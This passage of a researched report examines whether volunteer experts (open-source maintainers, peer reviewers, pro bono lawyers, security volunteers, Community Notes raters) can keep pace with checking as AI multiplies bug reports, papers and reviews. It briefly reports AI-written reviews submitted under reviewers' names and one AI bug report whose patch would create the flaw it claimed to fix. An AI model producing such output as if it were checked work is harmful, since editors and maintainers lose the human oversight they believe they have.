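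The 12 percent still isn't reassuring. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next five months or so, reports grew by 3,491 and patches by 532, more than six reports for each patch. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog. Four years is likely too pessimistic, because some of those flaws will prove trivial or not worth fixing, and patches always lag behind reports.

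Paid experts are also in short supply. Anthropic employs six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports, and says this human review limits the pace. About 28,000 candidate bugs have not had outside review or been sent to a maintainer. Anthropic also hasn't passed on some confirmed bugs, for lack of capacity. In May, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

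Findings can also bypass the firms and go straight to projects that ask for them, as 3,225 of the reported flaws did. The curl project joined such a scheme in October because Anthropic had found the serious flaw described above. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the project then received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. After about two weeks the maintainers had confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

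In that batch, the tool had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 percent, close to the 94 percent that the outside firms confirm. But the maintainers, who know the program, judged only 11 percent to be vulnerabilities, partly because they had recently raised their bar for what counts as one. An outsider could hardly have made these decisions for them, and the one backwards report illustrates why somebody has to make them.

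### Is it any fun?

In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a July post to a security mailing list, long-time free-software developer Russ Allbery (2026) gives the most careful account of why volunteers might give up. He notes that people have mostly maintained open-source packages as hobbies or as a side effect of other work. Their motives vary, but for most projects enjoyment is a large part of the motivation. Urgent security work has always been among the least enjoyable parts, and people do it mainly out of obligation. AI-driven reports increase that work, so maintaining software becomes less fun and fewer people will want to do it.

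Allbery thinks that the usual remedies fail for small projects. Many maintainers already have jobs and no time for more paid work, and almost nobody offers them enough money and security to leave those jobs. Making them feel guilty works for a while, but then they start to avoid the project altogether. Industry schemes such as Akrites, which as Allbery reads it would hand neglected projects to paid maintainers, may be more reliable, but then it is unclear why the original maintainers would do any further work. When asked to review newcomers' work for the good of the community, Allbery refused, calling code review "the worst task in software development".

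If this is right, it matters beyond software, because much oversight of AI is also dull or urgent. Non-market motives would then be weaker for the tasks AI leaves to humans than for those it is taking over.

The July pause fits Allbery's argument well. With no reports to handle, the curl team went back to writing and improving code, and Stenberg wrote that this reminded them why they do open source. curl's advisories also credit the people who report and patch a flaw, but not anyone who spends a day establishing that a reported flaw doesn't exist.

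The curl project is also evidence against Allbery. Its maintainers handled a rising load for months before they took a break, and they came back afterwards. Even during the flood, the project had accepted code from over 200 people in 2026 by Stenberg's letter of 21 November, more than in any earlier year. Only 14 people in all had contributed at least ten changes each, and five of them were newcomers. Some volunteers were submitting fixes for the minor flaws and bugs that the project now lists publicly.

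But these helpers did the kind of work Allbery expects people to like, finding and solving puzzles. Every fix needs a reviewer, and Stenberg reports spending more time on reviewing than before, so the volunteers' enthusiasm created more work for someone who earns an income from the project. Both the enthusiasm and the extra reviewing seem compatible with Allbery's view, as long as one adds that a public list of small, well-described problems can make some of the drudgery attractive. Nobody, including Allbery, claims to have counted how many maintainers are leaving other projects, so it is hard to say whether open source faces a crisis or only a bad year.

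### Projects that pay their staff

Allbery expects large, company-funded projects to be fine because they have already mostly switched from volunteers to employees. Early numbers are consistent with this. Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities that Firefox fixed in spring 2026 and 127 that Chrome fixed, up from 30. Mozilla and Google employ the engineers who do most of this work, and could presumably tell them to drop other things for a few weeks. These figures count fixed flaws, and we can't compare the share of reports that got attention without knowing how many arrived.

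Funding improves safety less for projects in the middle. Several people earn full-time or part-time incomes from curl, its founder works nights, and its code has had decades of scrutiny. Yet in October its key maintainers were, in Stenberg's words, "brought to the brink". A small project whose only maintainer has a day job might not have lasted through the summer.

A company that pays for software can also lose interest in it. The chip designer Arm bought Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts connections in small devices, in 2014. Its maintainers have announced that they will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg, whose program can use Mbed TLS, doubts that a new team with the necessary skill will appear by then, and may have to drop support for the library. The announcement, as Stenberg quotes it, gives no reason. If most of the maintainers are still company employees, as they used to be,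 this is a case of a paid project losing its experts all at once, whereas volunteers tend to leave one at a time.

### Doing the checking before the report arrives

Another response is to stop sending maintainers raw findings. Microsoft has a system of AI agents, codenamed MDASH, that finds vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), several of its engineers came from the team that won the US government's AI Cyber Challenge with a system that found and patched bugs without human help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, used MDASH on six open-source projects. They turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked private reports, about 16 per project.

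If there were 3,000 raw findings, sorting them at half an hour each, as in the Contrast Security example, would have taken the six projects 1,500 hours. Handling the 99 checked reports at four hours each would take them about 400 hours, most of them worthwhile. The projects avoided most of the labor because two companies with large budgets did the sorting, which helped the volunteers but isn't volunteer oversight.

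The 99 counts reports, so it doesn't show how many flaws the projects repaired. Ready-made fixes may also help less than the title of Wolf and Cochran's article suggests. If Stenberg is right that fixing a flaw is quick and assessing it is slow, a patch saves maintainers only the quicker part of the work. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. A patch helps most when the sender has also worked out whether the flaw can hurt anyone, which requires knowing how people use the program.

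Cornelißen claims good results from the same principle on a small scale. The service cross-checks each finding and attaches proof before any maintainer sees it, and 80 percent of its 120 reports to 15 projects have led to fixes, compared with 12 percent for Glasswing. Getting fixes from 15 hand-picked projects with eight reports each is much easier than getting them from 680 projects with thousands of reports between them, so the comparison is weak evidence of what careful checking would achieve at Anthropic's volume. It does suggest that maintainers respond when the sender has already checked and proved the findings.

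### When the help is also AI-written

Many of curl's new contributors use AI as well. In *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, Stenberg attributes the record partly to AI tools that give people the help and confidence to take part. Perhaps some of them will learn enough to become maintainers. In October, though, he had complained of uneven quality and of contributors who sent long AI-written explanations, and he suspected that some didn't understand the change their agent had made. The project cut the limit on open proposed changes to two per person.

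Under this report's definition, contributors who can't explain their changes aren't experts, so their contributions add work to check without adding anyone who can check it. The maintainers use AI review tools to catch mistakes, but a person still approves each change. It won't be clear how many of these newcomers become reviewers until someone follows them for a few years.

Maintainers still have to review AI-written changes that pass automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Newer agents very likely do better. But even if maintainers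 rejected far fewer changes, they would still have to read every one, because the tests don't show which ones are bad.

AI could also weaken the rewards that motivate maintainers. Koren, Békés and colleagues, in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), model a market in which AI agents choose and assemble open-source packages on a user's behalf. The user gets software more easily, but no longer reads the documentation, reports bugs or otherwise deals with the people who wrote the package. If maintainers depend on that contact for their returns, fewer of them start or share projects, and the quality of what remains falls. This result is theoretical and depends on how much of the return comes from direct contact with users.

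So far curl has had the opposite experience, with more contact than its maintainers can handle. But curl is famous, and newcomers can be proud of getting a change into it. A one-person library deep inside other people's software may get the AI-written bug reports without the eager helpers. Even the curl team decided on 5 December to wait until after the release to look at another 25 low-severity findings that Anthropic had sent that week.

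## Can unpaid academic reviewers keep up?

Academic peer reviewers do much the same work as curl's volunteers. They read a long document by a stranger, work out whether it is right, and explain what is wrong with it. They rarely get a fee, but most draw a university salary, so they ought to cope better than a programmer who maintains a library after work.

### Why reviewers say yes

When a paper arrives, an editor decides whether to send it to reviewers. Editors reject many papers at this stage, a step called desk rejection. For the rest, the editor emails people who have published on the subject until two or three agree to review. Each writes a report recommending a decision, and the editor then decides.

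The surveys by IOP Publishing and Lauer found that people agree to review out of interest in the paper or to return the favor. Some also feel a duty to their field, and others presumably want to stay on good terms with an editor who may later handle their own work.

Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, argue that several of the reasons researchers review without pay have weakened. Reviewing used to give people an early look at new results, but many researchers now post preprints, which anyone can read before peer review. Fields have grown, so a reviewer is less likely to know the editor. An emailed request conveys less interest in the reviewer's opinion than a posted one with a handwritten note did, and it is easier to ignore. Curiosity and reciprocity seem to have motivated reviewers partly because fields were small and communication was slow, so these motives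 can fade even when salaries stay the same.

A salary supports reviewing only if the university also leaves time for it. Hamid Jamali and two colleagues surveyed 139 editors of Australian journals and interviewed 27. Their article, *How peer review lost the plot* (Open Forum, 2026), reports that many editors said their universities no longer counted editorial work and reviewing when allotting staff hours. More than half rated finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge, and some sent 30 or more invitations to get two reviews. Several complained that authors who had just published in the journal then refused to review for it. These are editors' explanations of why other people decline, and editors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

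Even so, Aczel and colleagues estimated in 2021 that reviewers worldwide had spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 55,000 full-time jobs, a thousand times what the million hobbyists in the earlier calculation would supply. So people will do a lot of expert checking without a fee when an employer has already paid for their training and pays for most of their week. More recent data, however, suggest that reviewers have not kept pace with demand.

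### A bigger pool and fewer reviews each

Many journals handle their submissions through ScholarOne, a software system owned by Silverchair, which publishes data on it. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of reviewers in the system grew by 54 percent. But the rate at which they accepted invitations fell by nearly half, and the average number of invitations editors sent for each review rose from 2.3 to 4.5, as American Nurse reports.

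The pool of reviewers can grow while finding one gets harder, because its size is the number of people in it, not the number of reviews they do. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) adds that invitations rose by more than 100 percent and the acceptance rate fell from 43 to 22 percent. If invitations exactly doubled, editors got only about 2 percent more acceptances than in 2018. With 54 percent more people in the pool, each person did about a third fewer reviews on average.

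Suppose a typical reviewer used to get 100 invitations over some period and accept 43. With twice the invitations and 54 percent more reviewers, a typical reviewer would now get about 130. Accepting 43 of those would be a rate of 33 percent, so about half of the fall in the acceptance rate could come from editors asking each person more often. But the actual rate is 22 percent, or about 29 reviews, so the average reviewer is also doing less. These averages don't show whether established reviewers have cut back or newcomers review only occasionally.

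Failed invitations also take time. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply. At 4.5 invitations per review, that is about 18 days of waiting for each review secured, although editors can shorten the delay by inviting several people at once.

Part of the problem is whom editors ask. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) found that from 2018 to 2024 reviewing grew by 93 percent in South Asia, 80 percent in Southeast Asia and 63 percent in East Asia, while it fell by 5.7 percent in North America and 1.5 percent in Western Europe. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are also more likely to accept an invitation than those in the US, the UK or Western Europe. Bergstrom and Gross note that research output outside the West has grown faster than its share of invitations, presumably because editorial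 boards have not changed as much. Some willing experts are therefore probably not being asked. Silverchair also found that no search tool or database works as well as an existing relationship between editor and reviewer.

In the 2025 report, 59 percent of the reviewers surveyed named the technology as their biggest challenge, and only 21 percent named finding the time. These figures should be read with care because Silverchair asked the question in a pop-up window just after people had finished a review or submitted a paper, so those too busy to review were never asked as reviewers.

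Some evidence also suggests that the system is coping. The time between submission and acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018. That figure covers only accepted papers, so it leaves out cases like one described in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), in which an author waited ten months and the journal found only one reviewer. Silverchair's 2026 report nevertheless concludes that peer review still works, though unevenly and inefficiently, and that seems a fair reading of the figures up to 2025.

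### More papers, many of them written with AI

The figures for early 2026 are worse. Dahl, the Silverchair executive who runs ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter than a year earlier, after growth of 17 percent the year before. Submissions rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. The small journals, where growth is fastest, usually have part-time editors and little administrative help.

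Editors have kept much of the increase away from reviewers by rejecting more papers without review. Between 2022 and 2025, these desk rejections rose by 72 percent on ScholarOne, while all decisions rose by 43 percent. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17 percent. Many editors are volunteers too, so desk rejection moves the work from one unpaid group to another. It reduces the work only because a quick look takes less time than a full review.

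Dahl's data can't distinguish an increase in AI-assisted papers from real growth in research. Better evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. For *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the journal since January 2021 and on the text of 10,389 reviews. The journal received 42 percent more submissions in the 23 months to November 2025 than in the 23 months to November 2023. The number with little or no AI writing fell, so those with more AI writing account for the whole increase.

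Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has received 473 papers whose abstracts the detector scored as at least 70 percent AI. Editors rejected 70 percent of them without review. Reviewers read the other 144, and the journal invited revisions of 15, or about one in ten. Among reviewed papers with little or no AI writing, it invited revisions of about one in five. Reviewers therefore had to read about twice as many heavily AI-written papers for each one the journal invited back.

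The detector measures writing, and AI text may not be what makes these papers weak. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer predicted rejection, so AI text may mainly be a sign of which authors submit weaker work. For reviewers, though, it makes little difference whether AI produces weak papers or helps people who write weak papers submit more of them.

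To handle the increase, the journal went from six to eleven deputy editors, who do the first screening, and from about 30 to 60 senior editors, who manage the reviews. This kept most editors' workloads from rising, though some deputy editors handle more than 250 papers a year, about five a week. This is an encouraging example of volunteers responding to need, but *Organization Science* is one of the journals business schools use to rank themselves, and an editorship there is very prestigious. A small regional journal with 81 percent more papers probably couldn't double its staff so easily.

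The preprint server arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, who screen papers but don't review them in depth. In October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap and reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The cap does little if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers, and coauthors may be able to get around it by taking turns submitting.

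The Decoder reports that arXiv, which lacks the resources for detailed quality checks, had already decided to rely more on outside peer review to filter survey and position papers in computer science. This relieves arXiv's moderators but sends more papers to journals and conferences that are short of reviewers.

### How poor reviews attract weak papers

Bergstrom and Gross, whose paper appeared in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026, use a mathematical model to explain why the strain could feed on itself. In the simplest version, an elite journal has room for a fifth of all papers and another journal publishes the rest. Each paper has a true quality. The author has a rough idea of it, and the reviewers' score gives the journal another. Trying the elite journal costs the author effort and delay, so the author submits only if

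> chance of acceptance × reward for publishing there ≥ cost of trying

If the reward is five times the cost, a 20 percent chance is just enough. The journal then accepts the papers with the highest scores until it is full.

Authors of weak papers mostly stay away, as long as they expect reviewers to notice the weakness. When reviews are less accurate, luck plays a larger part. Weak papers have a better chance than before, good ones a worse chance, and more authors decide to try. Solving the model for four cases gives the share of all authors who submit to the elite journal:

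| | More accurate reviews | Less accurate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is 5 times the cost | 55% | 66% |
| Reward is 10 times the cost | 74% | 90% |

In the left column, a typical error in the review score is as large as the typical spread in quality between papers, and in the right column it is twice as large. Authors judge their own work equally well in all four cases.

Suppose the reward doubles because universities put more weight on famous journals. Submissions rise from 55 to 74 percent of all papers, so reviewers have about a third more to read. Editors must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less skilled ones, and accuracy falls. If it falls to the level in the right column, submissions rise again, to 90 percent. Reviewers then have over 60 percent more to read than at the start, but the journal publishes the same number of papers. Bergstrom and Gross think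 this is unlikely to continue until everyone submits everything. The process normally settles at a higher load.

Only the ratio of reward to burden matters in the model, so halving an author's burden has the same effect as doubling the reward. AI reduces the burden by making papers easier to write. But the burden also includes the months an author loses waiting for a rejection, and AI doesn't shorten those unless it speeds up the reviews.

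Adding more elite journals increases the load, because authors can send a rejected paper to each in turn, and every journal asks for new reviews. In an extreme case where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of journals, only the best fifth of papers are worth submitting, and all of them eventually get published. Reviewing then keeps weaker papers out only by discouraging their submission.

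This deterrent effect may be the most important lesson for checking AI. An author who submits a poor paper loses months, which discourages many poor submissions before any reviewer is involved. Someone who has an AI agent produce another report or code change loses almost nothing if an expert rejects it, so human checkers would have to do all the filtering.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured how quickly accuracy declines as reviewers take on more work. It also assumes that the quality of papers is fixed, although authors may polish a paper less if they expect careless reviews. Evidence from *Organization Science* fits the model's account of submissions better than its account of accuracy. Submissions to the journal rose steeply, but the editors still rejected most of the weak papers, and nearly all the articles it published had little AI writing in their abstracts.

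More desk rejection would help. Bergstrom and Gross find that it benefits authors, readers and reviewers when a single journal has its own reviewers. But when journals share reviewers, each journal gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests and only part of the harm from tiring the reviewers, so every journal sends out too many papers. Bergstrom and Gross also suggest sending fewer revised papers back to reviewers and letting reviews follow a rejected paper to the next journal. Journals with unpaid reviewers can't raise wages as an employer short of labor could, though some have tried fees and others have suggested prizes.

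### Making authors review

Machine-learning conferences have tried compulsion instead. ICLR introduced reciprocal reviewing for its 2025 conference, requiring people who submit papers to review some as well. Gan and Gan record that submissions rose 59.8 percent that year, from 7,262 to 11,603, while the list of reviewers grew from 8,950 to 18,325. At about four reviews per paper, the average reviewer would have had 3.2 papers to read in 2024 and 2.5 in 2025.

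The rule did not cover the area chairs who weigh those reviews, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the number of reviewers also grew faster than submissions that year, but papers per area chair rose from 11.2 to 13.0. An area chair who gets weak or conflicting reviews has to do some of the reviewing personally, so adding inexperienced reviewers can make the job harder even when the number of papers per chair stays the same.

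ICLR doubled its list of reviewers in a year, whereas ScholarOne, relying on goodwill, took seven years to gain 54 percent more. But the obligation to review works because authors want to publish at the conference, mostly to advance their careers, so it would lose its force if publications no longer helped anyone get a job. It also can't easily extend to work whose producers don't need the approval of the people checking it.

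For EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, every eligible author had to be available to review, except in extreme circumstances such as parental leave. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper on machine-learning conferences, calls the strictest form of this policy a "slow-acting poison" for review quality. It objects that not every author of an accepted paper is able or willing to review well, and that some know little about the typical submission. From July 2025, the conference's reviewing system let authors who technically qualified as reviewers ask for an exemption if they lacked the relevant expertise. The position paper recommends such exemptions, with authors still accountable for their share of the work and a way to call on willing reviewers when gaps appear.

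This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that the rule itself lowers quality. Gan found that ICLR reviews have become shorter and less confident, but that decline began in 2022, well before the rule. Rapid growth would bring in inexperienced reviewers even if all reviewers were volunteers. A fair test would give the same papers to drafted and voluntary reviewers and compare the errors they found.

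### Reviews that a machine wrote

Reluctant academics who are required to review can now have a language model do it for them. Manusights (2026), a vendor's blog, reports an analysis that classed 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were assigned at random and each paper had four reviews, about 61 percent of papers would have received at least one AI-generated review. AI detectors make mistakes, and the analysis didn't measure how many of these reviewers were required to review. ICLR responded with plans to make reviewers disclose their use of AI.

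Volunteer reviewers also use AI. Silverchair reports that 53 percent of reviewers use it for some part of the job, mostly without guidance from the publisher. At *Organization Science*, where reviewing is voluntary, more than 30 percent of recent reviews contain some AI-written text. Many of these reviewers may have read the paper carefully and used a model only to tidy their notes, which would do little harm.

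Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether AI changes what reviewers write about by comparing reviews of the same paper and adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Heavier AI use was associated with more attention to theory, less attention to data, and prose that was much harder to read. They measured attention crudely, by counting words such as "mechanism" or "sample". But the shift from data to theory is a concern, because serious errors in empirical papers are often in the data, and reviewers can easily comment on theory without looking at the data.

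Reviews with more AI writing had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors very likely ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. That protects the journal, but the editor has sent several invitations and waited some weeks for a report that is of little use. A journal could then appear to have enough reviewers while its editors do much of the checking.

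AI might still relieve reviewers if journals used it openly. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, published in the journal *Management Science*, proposes using language models as structured, trained frontline reviewers. A model could catch missing information and obvious inconsistencies before any person spent time on the paper. It would be a weaker check on papers that AI had helped to write, because similar models may miss the same errors. An editor who knows that a model wrote a report can ask a person to examine the data, but one who receives the same report under a professor's name may assume that someone already has.

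## How far does a sense of civic duty stretch?

Academics who review a paper may need the same favor next year. Duty matters more when an expert helps strangers who can't return the favor, and the best data on how much it motivates people come from American lawyers. Pro bono work is free legal work for people who can't afford a lawyer. The American Bar Association's model rules call it a professional responsibility and suggest 50 hours a year, and almost every state has adopted some version of the rule.

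### What lawyers give

*Supporting Justice* (Faith-Slaker, 2018) reported on a survey of almost 50,000 lawyers in 24 states. They gave an average of 36.9 hours of free work in 2016, but the median was 3 hours, 48 percent gave nothing, and only 20 percent reached the goal of 50 hours. Their top reasons for giving time were helping people in need, ethical obligation and professional duty, so the civic motive seems to be real, but the amount of work it produces varies widely from person to person.

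Only 7.3 percent of the lawyers who received the survey answered it, and those who do pro bono work were probably more likely to reply. Indiana's figures avoid much of this problem because the state collects them when lawyers renew their registration each year. According to *Lawyers Give Back*, 15,529 lawyers reported 248,940 hours of free work for 2024, or about 16 each, and nearly half reported giving neither time nor money. Two years earlier the average was about 19 hours.

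Lawyers at large firms do more pro bono work. Those at the 116 firms covered by the Pro Bono Institute's *Report on the Law Firm Pro Bono Challenge Initiative* (2026) averaged 53.8 hours in 2025, down from an average of 64.1 between 2005 and 2020. But of the 79 firms that answered a question about credit for pro bono work, 97 percent count at least some of it toward the billable hours they expect from each lawyer. The firm therefore donates much of this time, because it pays its lawyers for hours it could have sold.

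These firms give about one free hour for every 28 they bill to clients, so their giving would probably shrink if AI took over much of their paid work.

### What their clients need

Low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, such as evictions, custody disputes and unpaid wages, according to Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*. Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Southern California, estimated that just one hour of help with each household's problems would cost $42.8 billion at $200 an hour (Servantez 2015, *USC Gould Prof. Proposes Radical Change*). Doing that work for free would take 214 million hours, or 275 a year from every lawyer in private practice. Stanford's Rhode Center gives a similar figure of over 200 hours from every licensed lawyer, a larger group.

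Hadfield's figures also give the effect of smaller contributions:

| Free hours a year from each private-practice lawyer | Help with each problem |
|---|---|
| 16 (Indiana's average in 2024) | 3.5 minutes |
| 37 (the average in Faith-Slaker's survey) | 8 minutes |
| 50 (the Bar Association's goal) | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 22 minutes |
| 275 | 1 hour |

An extra 100 hours from every lawyer would be an enormous increase, but it would add only 22 minutes of help per problem. Even an hour per problem would not be much. In Faith-Slaker's survey, lawyers who gave limited help, such as advice or a single document, spent an average of 16.4 hours on their most recent case. If every problem took that long, each lawyer would have to give about 4,500 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. Many problems surely need less, but even a quarter of that figure is far more than lawyers now give out of duty.

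Volunteer work also takes up other experts' time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Civil Justice for All* notes that legal aid lawyers, who represent poor clients for a living, must train and supervise volunteers from other specialties. A patent lawyer may never have handled an eviction, and lack of relevant skill was the third most common barrier in Faith-Slaker's survey, after lack of time and family commitments. Lack of time was also the main obstacle in the Bar Association's next survey, according to Martinson's *Many Attorneys Not Meeting ABA's 50-Hour Pro Bono Goal* (2025).

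The free work is still valuable. Ohio's lawyers reported about 112,000 free hours in 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorneys Donate More Than 100,000 Hours in Legal Work*. That equals the work of about 62 full-time lawyers, which adds about a fifth to the capacity of the state's roughly 300 legal aid lawyers. Those 300 are far too few for the almost 2 million people eligible for their help.

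### Hackers and water plants

In 2024 Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, asked for volunteers to help protect water utilities from hackers. So many people replied that he closed the website after collecting 350 names, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. The project, DEF CON Franklin, is named after the DEF CON hacker conference and Benjamin Franklin, who started a volunteer fire department in Philadelphia. It sent out only people with at least ten years' experience. Most utilities needed basic help, such as replacing default passwords, so Braun had to lower some volunteers' expectations.

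Braun had imagined that 50,000 utilities would ask for free support. But small utilities doubted that China or Iran would care about them, and many distrusted outsiders. In 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers had partnered with five utilities. The project's list had 70 names for each of them, so at this stage it had enough experts but too few places to send them. It relied on the National Rural Water Association, which the utilities already trusted, to introduce its volunteers.

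By August 2026 the project had recruited nearly 450 volunteers and worked with utilities in seven states, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). The country has about 50,000 community water systems, and 91 percent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, so there is about one volunteer for every 100 small systems. If every volunteer gave 50 hours a year, as the Bar Association asks of lawyers, each small system would get about half an hour a year.

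Late that July, intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and roughly a dozen states have since reported similar activity. In August the project and the association launched a center in which five security companies monitor utilities' networks. When a company's software detects a problem, the company alerts the utility, which can fix it or ask for a Franklin volunteer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It seems sensible to have companies do the constant monitoring and volunteers do the occasional repairs that need judgment, since few people would watch a stranger's network every night out of duty. The arrangement still needs money, and its first funding came from a philanthropist, the craigslist founder Craig Newmark. Braun told The Record in 2025 that volunteers were "not the end solution" and that the government should eventually pay.

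### Crowds that check chatbots and posts

Many more people will help if the task is short and needs no credentials. In public red-teaming events, people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. At the best-known one, held at DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked eight language models and produced over 17,000 conversations. Sessions lasted 50 minutes, so if each person took one, the event supplied about 1,900 hours of testing, roughly a year's work for one full-time tester. A crowd can also find things one tester would miss, because people with different backgrounds try different things. But the testing ended after a weekend, and companies have since replaced the models.

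Community Notes, on the social network X, runs continuously on the work of volunteers, some of whom write short corrections to misleading posts while others rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyzed public data from September 2025 to March 2026, when 1.4 million people had enrolled and writers submitted 423,915 notes. Only 8.9 percent of the notes that people wrote appeared under a post, while 79.5 percent never got a verdict. Some of these had support from only one political side, but many lacked raters.

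Volunteers nevertheless did a lot of work, giving about 33.6 million ratings in those seven months. If each took 1.5 minutes, as R Street assumes, they spent 840,000 hours, equivalent to about 800 people working full time. That is about 15 times the 55 posts in the earlier estimate for a million hobbyists. But reading a note for 90 seconds isn't expert checking. The system measures whether people with different politics agree, and they can agree on something false. Raters also spent about 20 hours for each note that X displayed.

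Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been writing notes. X displayed 18 percent of theirs, twice the rate for human notes. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post, such as a joke, didn't need one. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. AI has made it much easier to write a correction, but volunteers still have to decide whether it is right and whether anyone needs it. Rating AI notes was also a better use of their time, since X displayed one for every 304 ratings, compared with one human note for every 908.

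Volunteers are slow when speed matters most. ISD sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that 10 percent received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. Volunteers' commitment may also be weakening. A few of the most active contributors told Indicator that they wanted to make the internet a slightly better place, but the share of new authors who wrote another note within four months fell from 67 percent to 54 percent. The numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched Grok, a chatbot that users can ask to check a post, Indicator reported. Nobody has established that Grok caused the decline, but people may well feel less duty to do a job that a machine seems to be doing.

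### Someone else will do it

The legal and water projects run short of hours because each client needs separate help. A different problem arises when one volunteer could help everyone, for example by fixing a flaw in a shared software library. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called it the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose n people would each gain U if at least one of them acted, and anyone who acts loses K, which is less than U. Each person would rather act than see nothing done, but would prefer that someone else act.

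If the people are alike and can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each of them to act with some probability. Let q be the chance that any one person waits. Acting gives a certain U − K, while waiting gives U unless all the others wait too. People are willing to do either only when the two are equal:

> U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody acts if all n people wait, which has a probability of q multiplied by itself n times:

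> chance that nobody acts = (K/U)^(n/(n−1))

If acting costs a quarter of what each person gains, K/U is 0.25, and the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

As the group grows, each person becomes less likely to act. The average number of people who act therefore stays around 1.4 or 1.5, while the chance that nobody acts rises toward 25 percent. A library that a thousand people could check may be less well protected than one that only two people could check.

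The model fits best when anyone could act but no one in particular is required to. It may help explain why none of the many companies that rely on curl bought a support contract during the July pause.

The model's assumption that everyone is alike matters a lot. For someone who enjoys the task, K is zero or less, so that person acts whatever the others do. If one person in 1,000 is like that, a group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly does. Large groups are therefore likely to find somebody for an interesting check, but much less likely to find somebody for a dull one, which hardly anybody enjoys.

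Giving one person the responsibility removes the dilemma, since that person has nobody else to wait for. The lattice panel took on one question under its members' own names, and curl has a security team that answers reports. Small groups help too, partly because their members can ask one another. A personal request may have some of the same effect. Lawyers in Faith-Slaker's survey said that having judges take part in asking would encourage them to do more pro bono work.

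Professional norms can work by making people feel guilty or face criticism for doing nothing. If K is the burden of acting, U is the benefit to each person when someone acts, and D is the guilt or criticism suffered by anyone who waits, then K − D replaces K in the formula for the chance that nobody acts. In a large group, when K is a quarter of U and D is a fifth of U, that chance falls from 25 percent to about 5 percent. If D is larger than K, everyone acts.

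The Bar Association's 50-hour goal evidently doesn't make half the profession feel that guilty. A firm can make the norm stricter by requiring pro bono work, as 11 of the 81 firms that answered the Pro Bono Institute's question do. About 83 percent of lawyers at those firms took part, compared with 70 percent at the others, though firms that already valued pro bono work may be more likely to require it. Participating lawyers at firms with a requirement averaged slightly fewer hours, 65.9 compared with 67.7. The Pro Bono Institute suspects that a minimum may encourage people to stop once they have met it.

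## Does paying volunteers weaken their own motives?

Poor litigants and small water systems get far less free expert help than they need. Paying experts is the obvious remedy, but the classic objection is motivation crowding, which means that payment might weaken the interest, pride or duty that leads people to work for free. If a fee brings in 10 hours of checking but discourages volunteers from giving another 20, the organization spends money and ends up with 10 fewer hours.

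### From blood to puzzles

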